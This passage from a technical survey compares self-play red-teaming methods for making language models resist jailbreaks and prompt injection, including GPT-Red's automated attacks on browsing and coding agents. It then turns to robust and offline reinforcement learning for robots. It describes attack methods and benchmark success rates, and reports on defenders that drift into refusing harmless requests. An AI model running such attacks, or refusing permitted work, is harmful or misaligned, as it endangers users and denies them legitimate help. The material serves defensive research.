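The proof also requires an attacker that can send any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker has to stay close to its seed, and a KL penalty discourages it from drifting from the original model's way of writing. Real users have neither restriction. Wen and colleagues' objection about averages also applies. If a defender scores 0.5 on 90% of its replies to some prompt and −1 on the rest, its average is 0.35, which satisfies the theorem even though one reply in ten is harmful.

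The theorem is a reason to try self-play, but whether it beats a fixed dataset is a question for experiments.

### Self-play against a fixed list of attacks

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, once on a fixed set of attacks and once by self-play. They then repeated both runs with added training on ordinary conversations. The table gives attack success rates on four benchmarks of disguised harmful requests, and the share of self-play's improvement that training on the fixed attacks achieved.

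| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Share | Fixed attacks, with conversations | Self-play, with conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 49% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 64% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 54% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 102% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 56% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 70% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 65% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 53% |

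The static proxy gets roughly half to two-thirds of the benefit, except on HarmBench's undisguised requests. Self-play added nothing there, since both methods cut attack success from 5.6% to 0.5% without the conversations.

The conversations reduced self-play's lead on three of the four benchmarks, but leaving them out lowered general answer quality, measured by win rate against GPT-4o. The original model's win rate was 36.9%. Without the conversations, it fell to 22.5% with fixed attacks and 21.0% with self-play. With them, the rates were 35.5% and 38.1%, respectively.

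During training, the defender that saw only fixed attacks looked better than the one trained against a live attacker. It quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its own training prompts, but that is weak evidence of how it would respond to other prompts.

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with two methods from the previous section. On Qwen2.5-7B, self-play lowered the success rate of WildGuardTest's disguised requests from 30.3% to 17.9%, while circuit breakers lowered it only to 29.7%. Latent adversarial training nearly eliminated harmful replies, but a Llama model trained with it answered only 0.4% of safe prompts that sound dangerous, down from 92.4%.

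All these benchmarks use fixed prompts that aren't adapted to the trained model. Liu and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks against the self-play version of the 14B model. The success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR, from 17.0% to 10.5% for AutoDAN, and from 76% to 66% for X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation. The comparison doesn't include the defender trained on fixed attacks, so the shares in the table may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

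### Refusing everything can be an equilibrium

La Malfa and colleagues show that the theorem's game also has a useless solution. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no reply has a higher expected reward than a refusal. The defender then can't do better than refusing every prompt. Since a refusal always earns 0, the attacker gains nothing by sending other prompts. Neither side can improve by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would also refuse harmless requests.

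An ideal defender refuses harmful requests and helps with all others. It is in equilibrium with an attacker that sends only harmful prompts, and it earns a reward of 0. A defender that also refuses harmless requests earns the same reward, because this attacker never sends any. The reward therefore can't be used to tell which of the two defenders training has produced.

Wen and colleagues' stricter equilibrium would exclude a defender that refuses everything, because refusing is not the best response to a harmless prompt. In theory, Self-RedTeam's actual rewards exclude it too. Against this defender, the attacker gets −2 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one (see the first table in this section). The attacker should therefore send harmless prompts, and the defender should then start answering them.

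The reward is designed to prevent blanket refusal, but it works only if the defender can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it can't, and half the prompts are harmful, refusing everything earns an average of 1 point and answering everything earns 0. Good disguises can therefore still push the defender toward refusing everything.

Some tests show signs of this. The Qwen models in Liu and colleagues' tests kept answering nearly all harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. But *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Liu and colleagues' published code answered 72.8% of such prompts, down from 98.8% before training. Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for that model, using a different judge.

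### One set of weights for both sides

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection concerns the shared weights. With one model π in both roles, the combined update for a single exchange follows

$$r\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) - \nabla \log \pi(\text{prompt})\big]$$

If the defender resists, r is positive, and the update makes the safe reply more likely and the failed prompt less likely. If the attack works, r is negative, and the update makes the harmful reply less likely and the successful prompt more likely. Two separate models could each learn their role without interference, but in a shared model, every change made for one role also alters the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict, so the two roles become consistent with each other and the model's attacks stop challenging its defense.

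The formula shows that such a conflict is possible, but not how large it is. A model given different instructions for each role may use partly different weights for each role. Self-RedTeam's attacker found more varied attacks than one trained against a fixed defender, so the pressure can't have vanished completely.

The proposed remedy freezes the original model and trains two small add-ons called LoRA adapters, one for each role, so updating the defender's adapter does not change the attacker's weights. Each adapter adds 1% to 3% to the model's parameters. The table compares attack success rates for the two designs on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

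| Model size | WildJailbreak, shared | WildJailbreak, separate | DAN, shared | DAN, separate | HarmBench, shared | HarmBench, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 88.5% | 72.1% | 60.3% | 32.0% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 7B | 72.6% | 75.6% | 42.3% | 38.3% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 14B | 66.1% | 70.6% | 46.7% | 44.6% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

Separation clearly helps the smallest model, but the results for the other two are mixed. Although it produced stronger attackers, these did not reliably produce stronger defenders. Against the original 7B model, the separately trained attacker succeeded on 24 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 9 for the shared one.

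The experiment also changes two things at once by separating the roles and training far fewer parameters. Some adapter runs collapsed into nonsense. The reward is the same as in Self-RedTeam, so separate adapters don't remove the equilibrium in which the defender always refuses.

### AdvGame and the trouble with scores

AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trains two complete models and drops the zero-sum reward. In a zero-sum game, the attacker is rewarded for any bad reply, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The attacker therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, which is the mistake training is supposed to correct.

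AdvGame's developers first tried GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and found it unstable. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt, scores them, and reinforces each according to

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If four replies score 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. The method relies on a judge that can meaningfully score a single reply, but the developers argue that language models are better at choosing between two replies.

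They switched to preference optimization. The judge picks a winner y_w and a loser y_l from two replies to prompt x, and the defender minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function and π_ref is the model before training. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser than it was under π_ref, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to that change. The attacker has a matching loss for pairs of prompts.

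This loss can also use text that a slightly different model wrote, so AdvGame generates its prompts and replies with running averages of the two models. The averages change more slowly than the models themselves, which damps the chase between attacker and defender. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
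| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with preferences, fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame with preferences, learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The fixed attacker achieved 99%, 87% and 82% of the learning attacker's gain on the three benchmarks. Most of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam therefore seems to come from something other than the attacker's learning, such as the preference judge or the separate models.

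On Llama-3.1-8B, the GRPO version appears to be the best defender, with an attack success rate of 0.3% on DAN, but it answered only 45.6% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The results against adaptive attacks are more mixed. AdvGame does much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR, which rewrites prompts, but no better against GCG, which uses gradients to search for text to append. PAIR succeeded on 45.0% of requests against the original Qwen model, 37.2% after Self-RedTeam and 7.2% after AdvGame with preferences. The figures for GCG were 61.6%, 23.4% and 25.3%. This comparison did not include the model trained against the fixed attacker.

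### Stable training with a narrow attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues later got GRPO to work in a system called AdvGRPO. They made three additions:

- They trained the attacker alone before the contest began. When both models start from scratch, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.
- They updated each side for ten steps at a time.
- They standardized each kind of reward separately before adding them up, so that a reward with a wide spread couldn't drown out the others.

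To find out which addition mattered, they removed one at a time and trained each version three times. The table gives the average attack success rate ± the standard deviation across runs.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% |
| Attacker not trained beforehand | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |
| Sides alternate every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% |
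| Rewards not standardized separately | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% |

Every version trained stably, so none of the three additions explains why GRPO worked here and failed for AdvGame. The two systems also differ in their judges, their rewards and how much of each model they train. The additions probably make the defender safer and the outcome more predictable, but with only three runs per version, many of the differences are within the noise.

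Although training was stable, the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings over the run, much as a GAN's generator can collapse onto a few images. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published remedies for keeping word choice varied. One stabilized the variety of words but didn't change the dominant strategy. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead, as PIPETTE does with its attacker. The narrow range of attacks may also explain why the defender remained fairly weak on DAN, whose jailbreaks look nothing like them.

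### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version of the contest at OpenAI. GPT-Red is an attacker trained mainly for prompt injection. Its opponents are agents doing ordinary tasks, such as browsing, reading email or writing code.

In each round, the training system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and one place where the attack may go, such as a web page or file. GPT-Red, the attacker, can test drafts on the defender before it submits a final attack. Automatic checks give it zero reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender then resumes its task and earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing the job.

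Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in smaller controlled runs, not in the full GPT-Red run. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. The same curve could appear if the two sides were cycling, as in the xy game, without getting better overall. In that case, later attackers should have lost some of their skill against early defenders, so the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender, including early ones.

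In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn were also more prone to collapse, and did worse against unfamiliar models. With many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, the attacker has to find out what its current opponent is weak against. In an early run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others, suggesting that the attacker had tailored them to each model.

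Another experiment bears directly on whether the attacker needs to learn. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Searches against the current defender | Learns during training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | No | No |
| Frozen model with query access | Yes | No |
| Self-play | Yes | Yes |

Self-play gave the fastest improvement and the most robust final defender on direct prompt injections that were not in the training data. The paper plots the results but doesn't state the size of the gaps, so we can't calculate a share of the robust gain from them. The results agree in direction with AdvGame's comparison, but Wen and colleagues found a lower attack success rate with a frozen attacker than with a learning one. The benefit of a learning attacker evidently depends on the setup, and perhaps on whether its attacks stay varied enough for the defender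 to learn from them.

Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers.

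### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, rather than against GPT-5.6, the model it wanted to protect. It then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks and trained GPT-5.6 on them. A compute-intensive min-max loop thus produced training data for a different model. This setup counts as a frozen attacker if GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during GPT-5.6's training, and as a fixed dataset if it could not. It is unclear from the published accounts which was the case.

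Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on some datasets and a whole field, agentic coding, that they had left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. This is good evidence that training on weak attacks helps against stronger and less familiar ones, although nearly half the attacks still succeeded in some tests.

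Other results look far better. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, under 4% of attempts succeeded. Only one of the human attacks from the competition was graded a success, and that turned out to be a grading error. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in one category of direct injections, compared with only 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports an overall failure rate of 0.05% against GPT-Red's direct injections.

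These are a developer's tests of its own product, and several features limit what they can establish:

- GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and many of the test attacks. A user with a different style of attack might do better than 0.05%.
- The human attacks come from a 2025 competition, so nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6.
- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much besides GPT-Red's data. Intermediate models had also trained on attacks from its predecessors.
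- OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, for the sensible reason that it is good at breaking models, so outsiders can't rerun the tests that depend on it.
- GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content, so success against prompt injection may not carry over.

OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals. Wallace and colleagues note that the tests leave out the product's other safeguards, which makes attacks look more successful than they would be in use. The study lacks a control version of GPT-5.6 trained with the same effort on attacks from humans or an untrained model, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement required self-play.

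### When stored attacks go stale

Reusing a trained attacker's output across models reduces the compute needed per model. If training the attacker takes as much compute as post-training one model, and three models use its attacks, the attacker adds a third to each model's post-training compute. Reuse saves compute only while the attacks are still useful for training the next model.

Wallace and colleagues replayed stored attacks from GPT-Red's training against several GPT-5 models. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models as on later ones. Some of that decline is intended, but an attack that always fails is of little use for training. In a method like GRPO, a group of replies that all get the same score produces no update. If an attack succeeds with probability 0.05% on each attempt and training samples eight replies per prompt, only 0.4% of groups will contain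 a successful attack. If it succeeded half the time, more than 99% of groups would contain both successes and failures.

Stored attacks can also stop working while the model is still vulnerable. GPT-Red's attacks were often specific to one defender, so a new model may resist the stored attacks but not others. New tools also create vulnerabilities that no stored attack exploits. A developer can check whether a collection is out of date by running a current attacker against the current model. If stored attacks succeed 1% of the time and new ones succeed 20% of the time, the collection needs replacing.

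Old attacks are still useful as tests because later training can undo earlier protection. For GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from previous testing periods to check that they still failed, and also ran new rounds with its latest internal attackers.

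## Caution in reinforcement learning when the environment is uncertain

A robot's real motors, load and floor will differ from the ones it was trained on in simulation. Worst-case methods treat that difference as if an adversary had chosen it, though there is usually no human attacker, and train the robot to cope with the most harmful difference.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task by its states, the actions available in each, a reward r for every step and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state s′. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there on, with each further step discounted by a factor γ below 1. In a robust MDP, the robot knows only that T belongs to an uncertainty set 𝒯. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*,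 build on the robust Bellman equation, which defines each state's value through the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Suppose a fast route leads to a state worth 10 with probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. A slow route always leads to a state worth 6. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the inner minimum sets the fast route's probability to 0.5, so the fast route is worth 4.5. The slow route is worth 5.4, so the robot takes it. A planner that assumed a probability of 0.8 would value the fast route at 7.2 and choose that one.

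Taking the minimum separately for each state and action is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. Under this assumption, repeatedly applying the Bellman equation converges to the robust value. Otherwise, the problem can become intractable.

Rectangularity can also make a robot far too cautious. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a tiled hall and then a carpeted one, and its tires have either high or low grip. With high grip, the tile takes 2 minutes and the carpet 10. With low grip, the tile takes 10 and the carpet 2. The trip takes 12 minutes either way, but a rectangular adversary can pick low grip on the tile and high grip on the carpet, so the robot plans for 20 minutes.

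### An adversary that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) introduces RARL, a method that trains a simulated robot and an adversary in turn. The adversary applies forces to the robot, for example by pushing a walker's feet, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. A limit on the force defines the uncertainty set, and Pinto and colleagues warn that setting this limit too high makes learning unstable.

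Even with no adversary at test time, the best RARL policy scored higher than ordinary training on a walking task (5,854 vs. 5,418) and a running task (5,444 vs. 5,093), but slightly lower on swimming and hopping. RARL policies also performed better when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed. The comparison did not include training in randomized simulators. *RRLS*, a 2024 benchmark, later found that randomization had a better worst case than RARL on several tasks. It also found that RARL's average score was below that of ordinary training on most tasks.

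### How the contest can destabilize a controller

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL on linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard model in control engineering. In their one-dimensional example, x could be the tilt of a balancing robot, u the controller's force and w the adversary's:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t - 0.45u_t - 0.15w_t, \qquad \text{cost}_t = x_t^2 + u_t^2 - 2.0736\,w_t^2$$

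The last term charges the adversary for using force. If both sides respond in proportion to the tilt, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx, each step multiplies the tilt by m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The robot stays up only if m is between −1 and 1. Adding up the costs from a starting tilt of 1 gives

$$C(K,L) = \frac{1 + K^2 - 2.0736L^2}{1 - m^2}$$

Training can start from K = −4.6 and L = 0, where m is 0.63 and the system is stable. As the adversary raises L to 2.4, m rises to 0.99 and the total cost rises from 37 to 513. The penalty on the adversary's force never offsets this increase, because the total cost grows without limit as m approaches 1. The adversary therefore has no best response, and improving the adversary knocks the robot over. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

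A better starting controller can fail too. Against K = −6.6, the adversary does have a best response, L = −2.56. But if the controller then trains for long against that fixed adversary, it can reduce C without limit by moving K toward −2.92, where m reaches 1. This happens because the cost formula subtracts the adversary's effort, so the controller can lower C by letting the robot fall.

Zhang and colleagues proved that two measures together restore convergence:

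- **A robustly stable start.** The initial controller must keep the system stable against the adversary's best response, which must exist. In control theory, this means that a suitably weighted H∞ norm, the largest factor by which the controller lets disturbances grow, is below 1.
- **A nearly solved inner loop.** Training must find the adversary's best response before each small controller update.

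With a suitable initial controller, every later controller remains robustly stable, and the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N after N updates. Gradient descent made an unsuitable controller suitable by lowering its H∞ norm. The controller that started at −4.6 then converged even when each side took only one step at a time.

The theorem doesn't cover walking robots, because their dynamics aren't linear, but the underlying imbalance may be common. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* observes that learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller when the system is hard to stabilize.

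### Averaging over random simulators

Domain randomization trains the robot in many simulators with randomly chosen properties, such as mass and friction. It has no adversary, and it maximizes average performance:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V_T^\pi\big]$$

where 𝒟 is the distribution of simulators and π is the policy. The average can favor an action with a terrible worst case. Suppose nine out of ten simulators have a dry floor and one has an icy floor:

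| Action | Score on dry floor | Score on icy floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Walk | 80 | 60 | 78 | 60 |

Randomization selects running, although a running robot always falls on ice. It would select walking only if more than a quarter of the simulators were icy. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a compromise called EPOpt, which optimizes the average over the worst fraction of simulators. Over the worst fifth, running averages 50 and walking averages 70, so EPOpt selects walking.

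Actions can become indistinguishable under a strict worst case if it covers conditions that the robot will never meet, so the designer has to leave those conditions out. For example, if someone adds a frictionless floor on which running and walking both score 0, the two actions have the same worst case, and the robot has no reason to prefer walking on ice.

Zouitine and colleagues compared methods on 11 simulated tasks in which friction, mass and sometimes a third property were uncertain. Their standard for comparison was M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that sets these properties directly. In the table, ordinary training scores 0, and a score of 1 means an improvement over it equal to the size of M2TD3's change. The worst-case column therefore shows the share of M2TD3's gain in robustness that each method achieved, averaged over tasks.

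| Method | Worst case | Average over environments |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 0.00 | −1.71 |
| Domain randomization | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| IWOCS | 1.88 | 3.01 |

Randomization achieved 70% of M2TD3's worst-case gain, and better average performance, without an inner loop. But that percentage ranged from 2% to 114% across tasks, so 70% is a poor estimate for any one robot.

More randomization isn't always better. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that training on a narrow range of simulators often helped, but widening the range could undo the gain. A policy that must work in every simulator may move too cautiously for a precise task. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the real robot first and randomizing only what remains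 uncertain. For example, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a four-legged robot for which randomization failed until engineers built a better model of its motors.

Averaging also has some theoretical support when measurements are good. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, with a well-chosen distribution, randomization improves at the best possible rate as data accumulate. The best known bound for worst-case control is looser, perhaps because caution unavoidably reduces performance.

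Randomizing the training environment sometimes protects against conditions that training did not include. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained language models to use software tools under several kinds of disturbance, but not runtime errors. The training still closed about 27% of the performance gap that runtime errors caused, apparently because the models had learned to retry more persistently.

### A sequence of ordinary training runs

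IWOCS, Zouitine and colleagues' own method, keeps the search for a worst environment but avoids training two sides against each other:

1. Train an ordinary policy in one simulator.
2. Search the uncertainty set for the simulator in which the current policy does worst.
3. Train another ordinary policy there.
4. Estimate each action's value under every policy trained so far, keep the lowest estimate, and choose the action for which that is highest.
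5. Repeat from step 2 until the search finds nothing worse.

Each training run uses a fixed environment, so the rotation of a min-max game can't occur during a run. Adding a simulator can only lower the estimates in step 4, so the sequence also converges, though it may not reach the true robust solution. In large tasks, the method needs a rule for deciding when each policy's estimates are reliable, and it falls back on a policy trained by domain randomization when no policy's estimates are.

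Two hopping tasks, at 6.34 and 4.64, raise IWOCS's average to 1.88. The median is 1.12, and IWOCS beat M2TD3 on six of the 11 tasks. IWOCS also used a different base algorithm, SAC, whose entropy bonus may itself add robustness. The result is still good evidence that a developer can separate the search from the training without losing the protection.

### Penalties that stand in for uncertain rewards

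The exact formulas for linear classifiers have counterparts in reinforcement learning. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that penalizing a policy can be equivalent to planning for uncertain rewards. Suppose the adversary may change the list of rewards in a state by a vector Δ of Euclidean length at most α. If π_s lists the policy's action probabilities there, then

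$$\min_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\alpha} \pi_s\cdot(r_s+\Delta) = \pi_s\cdot r_s - \alpha\lVert\pi_s\rVert$$

A policy that always picks the same one of four actions has length 1 and loses α. A policy that picks each action with equal probability has length ½ and loses α/2, because its expected reward depends less on the reward for any single action.

Uncertain transitions need a penalty that also depends on the values of the next states, because a change in the transition probabilities does more harm when those values are large. If the adversary can change the table of transition probabilities by at most β in norm, the extra penalty is γβ‖V‖‖π_s‖. This can overstate the danger because it ignores the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The penalty changes as training updates V, but computing it doesn't require a search for the worst-case transitions.

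Many reinforcement-learning methods already add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this bonus also protects against an adversary. For a single decision among n actions, suppose the adversary may add c_a to the reward for each action a, as long as the average of e^(−c_a) is at most 1. The worst case is then

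$$\min_c \sum_a \pi(a)\,(r_a + c_a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r_a + H(\pi) - \log n$$

where H is the entropy. Since log n is a constant, maximizing the reward plus entropy also maximizes the worst case. The uncertainty set is peculiar, though. With two actions, the adversary can lower one reward by 0.5 only if it raises the other by at least 1.05, and it can never lower either by as much as 0.69. A larger weight on the entropy bonus widens these limits in proportion.

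The result for uncertain dynamics is weaker. It gives only a lower bound on worst-case performance, and it requires replacing the reward with its logarithm and adding a bonus for unpredictable next states. An ordinary entropy bonus therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot can handle changed dynamics, such as an icy floor.

An earlier version of the work, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), also proves a converse, that for any set of possible rewards, some single reward function makes entropy-based training produce a robust policy. But the proof constructs that reward from the robust policy, so a developer would have to solve the min-max problem before replacing it.

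| Method | What the adversary may change | What the method optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | Forces at chosen points, up to a limit | Performance against the trained adversary |
| Domain randomization | Nothing, since a fixed distribution selects the simulator | Average performance |
| IWOCS | Simulator properties within set ranges | Worst case among the simulators found |
| Penalty on policy length | Rewards, within a fixed distance | Exact worst case |
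| Penalty on policy length and value | Rewards and transitions, within fixed distances | Exact worst case if the changed probabilities needn't be valid |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards, with cuts offset by increases elsewhere | Exact worst case |
| Entropy bonus with a modified reward | Dynamics, within limits set by the training dynamics | A lower bound on the worst case |

### Which methods hold up in 2026

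*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 algorithms under 220 kinds and strengths of disturbance. Robust methods outscored standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances but by only 5.1 under the most severe, where both groups did worse. Domain randomization combined with SAC did best when the dynamics changed or the robot's actions arrived late, while a method with a trained adversary did best when sensor readings or actions were wrong. Some of these differences come from the base algorithms, so the results don't isolate the benefit of an adversary.

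A separate test on a robot arm opening a drawer shows that high average performance can hide safety violations. Randomized training matched the 99.6% task performance of SPiDR, a method that adds a safety penalty where predictions from randomized simulators disagree. But SPiDR kept the arm's joints within their safety budget in 84% of episodes, while plain randomization never did. In this case, a penalty aimed at the actual danger provided the safety that randomization alone did not, again without an adversary.

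### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the robot learns only from recorded experience. The main danger is that it will overestimate the value of an action that nobody tried. For example, from records of an arm moving slowly, it might extrapolate that moving fast is worth 120 when it is really worth 20. It would then choose to move fast because of this error and never correct it, whereas a robot that could experiment would soon discover the mistake.

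TD3+BC handles this with a fixed penalty for departing from the recorded action. As *Expert or not?* (2025) writes it, the policy π maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big]$$

where D is the dataset and Q estimates an action's value. If the recorded action is 0.2, λ is 0.1 and Q rises by 3 for each unit of movement, the best choice is 0.2 + 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.35. The robot moves somewhat faster than the records, however good the estimate makes faster movement look.

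MOPO instead penalizes uncertain predictions. It trains several models of the environment and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the reward. If three models predict a next speed of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, their standard deviation is 0.08. If they predict 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, it is 0.65, so the penalty is eight times as large. The method fails if all the models make the same mistake.

Adversarial versions search for a pessimistic explanation of the data. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced ATAC, which trains a critic to find value estimates that fit the records but make the new policy look worse than the policy that produced them. Copying the old policy always ties with it, so a successful learner has a safe fallback. Under standard assumptions, the paper proves that ATAC improves on the old policy for a wide range of settings. *RAMBO-RL*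 (2022) instead trains the model of the environment to make the policy do badly while still fitting the data:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\hat T}\Big\{\lambda V_{\hat T}^{\pi} - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big]\Big\}$$

### Does the offline adversary earn its cost?

D4RL, a common benchmark, scores policies so that 0 matches random behavior and 100 roughly matches an expert. These are averages over eight locomotion datasets:

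| Method | Source of caution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Copies the records | 53.8 |
| TD3+BC | Fixed penalty on new actions | 65.6 |
| MOPO | Penalty on model disagreement | 81.6 |
| RAMBO | Adversarial model | 85.1 |

The top and bottom halves are only roughly comparable because their scores come from different papers. The scores for behavior cloning and TD3+BC come from *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and those for MOPO and RAMBO come from *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). MOPO and RAMBO can be compared more directly. Across the 12 D4RL datasets in the second paper, RAMBO totaled 804.1 and MOPO 769.6. The gap was much wider on the nine datasets from another benchmark, NeoRL, where RAMBO totaled 382.8 and MOPO 258.1.

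Two methods with better penalties close that gap without an adversarial model. Count-MORL, which penalizes actions that are rare in the data, scored a total of 927.5 on D4RL. The other method, which lowers the estimated value of actions absent from the data, scored 466.3 on NeoRL.

RAMBO's adversary may also contribute little. Its published setting for λ is only 0.0003. On one dataset, Qiao and colleagues found no clear difference in the value estimates between that setting and λ = 0, which turns the adversary off. At 0.05 the estimates collapsed to very negative numbers, and at 0.1 the gradients exploded as well. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) also reports unstable learning curves for RAMBO. A developer therefore has to look for a λ large enough for the adversary to have an effect but small enough to keep training stable.

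Changing the search can fix this. Qiao and colleagues' own method, ROMI, samples slightly altered versions of each recorded next state and finds the one with the lowest value. The model then learns to predict next states with values close to that minimum. ROMI remained stable when the size of the alterations varied a thousandfold, and scored 953.5 in total on D4RL and 472.2 on NeoRL, the highest totals in the comparison. These were only 3% and 1% above the best penalty-based methods, and ROMI's nested optimization requires extra compute.

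Published scores often don't show how much tuning a method needed. To measure this, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, trained policies with randomly drawn settings, then used a limited number of trial episodes to choose among eight of them. ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC, was the best method for at least one trial budget on five of nine datasets, and IQL, another method without an adversary, was the best on four. Outside locomotion, MOPO and two similar methods never ranked above sixth of ten and failed to beat behavior cloning. A million updates on the same chip took 3.1 minutes for TD3+BC, 6.8 for ReBRAC and 14.0 for MOPO.

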